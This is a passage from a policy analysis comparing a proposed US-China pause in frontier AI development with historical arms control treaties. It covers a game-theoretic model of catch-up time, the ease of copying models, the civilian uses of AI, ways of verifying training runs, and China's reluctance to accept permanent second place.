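Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8, where the calculation stops because the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. Nor is one possible at the original cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader, since it would then catch up in 4.4 months. For comparison, the United States and China pause for five years in Plan A, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project.

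Gan presents these dates as illustrations. He chose the values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2 and the cost of monitoring without data. The model also assumes that every detection is true and public, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that second window shrinks too, the date can fall to month 12.4. The model treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though the leader in this example would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule. When Gan replaces the game's mild catastrophe risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

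The model's finding that catch-up time shrinks is more robust than its dates, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. If the parties also froze their stocks of chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay the same, although better methods developed in secret could still shorten it. The MIRI draft does not cap those stocks. Weapons treaties had a milder version of this problem. Under the Iran deal, warning time would have shrunk in later years as Iran installed the better centrifuges the deal allowed.

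### Copying and moving

A trained model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it, send it abroad and run it wherever there are enough suitable chips. A missile silo cannot appear in another country overnight, and stealing a warhead gives the thief only one. McNamara expects this difference to put heavy pressure on any attempt to contain dangerous AI by stigma alone, because nuclear weapons are hard to reproduce well, while many AI systems are easy to reproduce once somebody has paid for the original work.

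Because models can be copied, inspectors also have to detect violations sooner. Inspectors who found an illegal battleship on the day of its launch could still demand that its owner scrap it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that detecting a forbidden training run after the model has been copied gives the other side information but no warning. He therefore wants monitoring to work during training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious runs.

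The chips, at least, are as hard to copy as missiles. A country that steals a model but has few chips can run it only on a small scale, so a limit on hardware still restrains it.

The spread of ideas can even make a pause safer for the leader by lengthening the response window, though a copied model could wipe out the lead in a day. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, adopt proven efficiency gains, and benefit from published research and perhaps from theft. A follower that depends on the leader for its progress slows down when the leader stops. Gan's follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, so it needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops, compared with six if it had kept pace by its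 own research alone.

### Civilian use

Battleships had no civilian use, but the same AI model may answer customers' questions, write software and help plan a cyberattack. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "no industrialization." Those states did, however, restrict particular products of industry, including poison gas and exploding bullets.

Arms control negotiators did not always choose the right boundary. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could argue that it was lawful to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Governments drafting AI limits also have to guess how a new technology will develop, and a narrow definition could fail in the same way.

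Limits on AI would also affect a large civilian industry. Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the market for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol. Comparing that market with Nvidia, which was worth $4 trillion in 2025, exaggerates the difference because it sets sales against a company's stock-market value. Even rivals depend on each other's models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

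A limit could apply to activities instead of technologies, by banning large training runs but letting people use existing models. Scher describes a physical way to do this. Chips that train a model together must exchange large updates after every step, while chips that run a finished model need to exchange little data with distant chips. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 64 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Ordinary use would continue, but a large training run would become very inefficient.

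A limit on the connections between chips would weaken if developers learned to train across slow connections. It also depends on the models already in use being safe to run at scale. If those models can do AI research themselves, someone who measures only the traffic between chips may be unable to tell research from ordinary use.

### AI that helps to build better AI

Having more battleships did not give a navy better naval architects, and warheads do not design new warheads. Iran's centrifuges are a slightly closer parallel to AI, because running them taught engineers how to build and operate better ones. But it was still people who had to learn, and that limited how fast the knowledge could grow.

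Unlike weapons, AI systems can do part of the research themselves. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with a model that surpasses human scientists in every field as with one that can automate machine-learning engineering. Getting from the lower level to the higher one takes 18 months at full speed, about 15 for the first half of the capability scale and about three for the second. If an inspector needs three months to confirm a suspicion, capabilities might therefore advance only a little in that time early on, but by half the scale near the end. These figures are also assumptions, but if better AI greatly speeds up AI research, a late breakout is faster than an early one.

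Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could grow into a lasting monopoly, the leader might be less willing to negotiate and would have little reason to accept monitoring that weakened its advantage.

Scher thinks the incentives may instead discourage states from breaking out of an agreement. A state gains power over its rivals by owning nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence that did not share its makers' goals would kill them along with everyone else. A government that believed this would expect to gain nothing by breaking out. Scher concedes that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Whether self-improving AI makes an agreement harder or easier may therefore depend less on the technology than on whether governments expect it to give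 them power over their rivals or to kill everyone.

### Private owners

The governments that signed nuclear arms treaties also owned and controlled the missiles, but private companies build frontier AI. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. McNamara notes that the scientists who shaped nuclear arms control worked on government programmes, whereas AI specialists are closer to commercial interests.

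A state can still make a promise on behalf of its companies and enforce it through national law. Daley imagines an agreement that obliges laboratories, cloud providers and data-centre operators to keep records that reveal any tampering. Governments may already be moving towards this kind of control. MacCarthy writes that the United States has used export controls as a de facto licensing system, deciding which models companies may release to everyone and which only to approved users, and that China is moving in the same direction.

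Private ownership therefore looks like the easiest of these differences to overcome, at least for companies that want to stay in business in their own country. It may even help inspectors. Scher notes that companies like to announce their big data centres, and hopes that most firms will obey the law and that employees will report those that don't. Militaries did not publicise their missile programmes in this way. Middlemen are harder to deal with. The American export rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

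### Tests, factories and records

Other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion with seismometers and follow a missile in flight with radar, but a developer can test even the most dangerous AI model inside an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing. Even auditors who are present may get different scores from the same model.

An outsider has a better chance of seeing the training. Daley calls a large run a reasonably visible industrial event because it needs many chips, a lot of power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He grants that compute is only a warning sign of what a model can do.

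Inspectors also have an advantage because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher cautiously estimates that about three factories make the main processing part of all such chips, so monitors could track new chips from those factories.

Machine records may be a larger advantage, because inspectors can check them by repeating the work, whereas no arms inspector could repeat a Soviet nuclear test to check its declared yield. In a method Scher describes, a company hands over enough information about its past computations for someone else to rerun small parts of them. If the results match, the rest of the record is probably genuine. If the company had falsified 1% of the record, an inspector who reran 300 randomly chosen pieces would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

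The method does not cover chips that the company never declared, and research on it is at an early stage. Rerunning part of a computation also requires letting someone see that part, which could reveal training methods that the company may consider its most valuable secret.

### Better monitoring, more secrets

Daley argues that with AI, the conflict Coe and Vaynman described between checking compliance and keeping secrets can grow as monitoring improves. His test case is a modest agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop training.

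Even a narrow report could reveal a good deal. Usage totals over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing facilities are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images and data on hiring and power use to estimate when the next model is due. AI makes such analysis more powerful. A government that stores the data can also analyse it again in five years with better systems, so the inspected country has to consider what its rival might learn later as well as now.

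Daley expects fear of spying and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A country that fears spying releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Something similar happened in the test-ban debates, where opponents made the most generous assumptions about how well a state could muffle an explosion and treated any remaining chance of a hidden test as a reason to reject a ban.

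Daley wants designers to aim for "filterability". The monitoring system would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Cryptography can help, because some methods prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also proposes joint technical trials before governments harden their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such trials for the nuclear test ban, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds.

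The loop is plausible but has not been observed, since no AI agreement of this kind exists. If the argument is right, Gan's dates are too optimistic, because his monitoring cost covers resources but leaves out the damage from exposed secrets. If that damage were as large as the monitoring cost, the total would double, and in his example doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

### Nobody wants to sign for second place

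The comparison with weapons holds closely in one respect. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Japan rejected the naval ratio in the 1930s for much the same reason. Even if a pause specifies no ratio, it preserves the gap between the two countries for as long as both stop where they are.

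Chinese commentators already suspect this motive. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (September 2026) quoted two who read the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect a shrinking lead. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the article is better evidence of the line Beijing wants to promote than of what its negotiators would accept. The nuclear precedent may not appeal to Chinese negotiators either. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion piece, recounts that when its American writer brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination in Beijing, his Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

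Gan's model gives a formal reason to take the weaker side's position seriously. If both sides expect the leader to win 55% rather than 50% of the control at stake in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. Cooperation can then last only until month 10.8, rather than month 18.9.

Salib concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but the deal would still have to offer China something better than permanent second place. A common ceiling above both countries' present level would do that, because China could catch up while the United States waited at the ceiling. But equal limits would take away the United States' existing advantage, which was its objection when Japan demanded equal fleets.

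American advocates of slowing down often want a bigger lead first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer.
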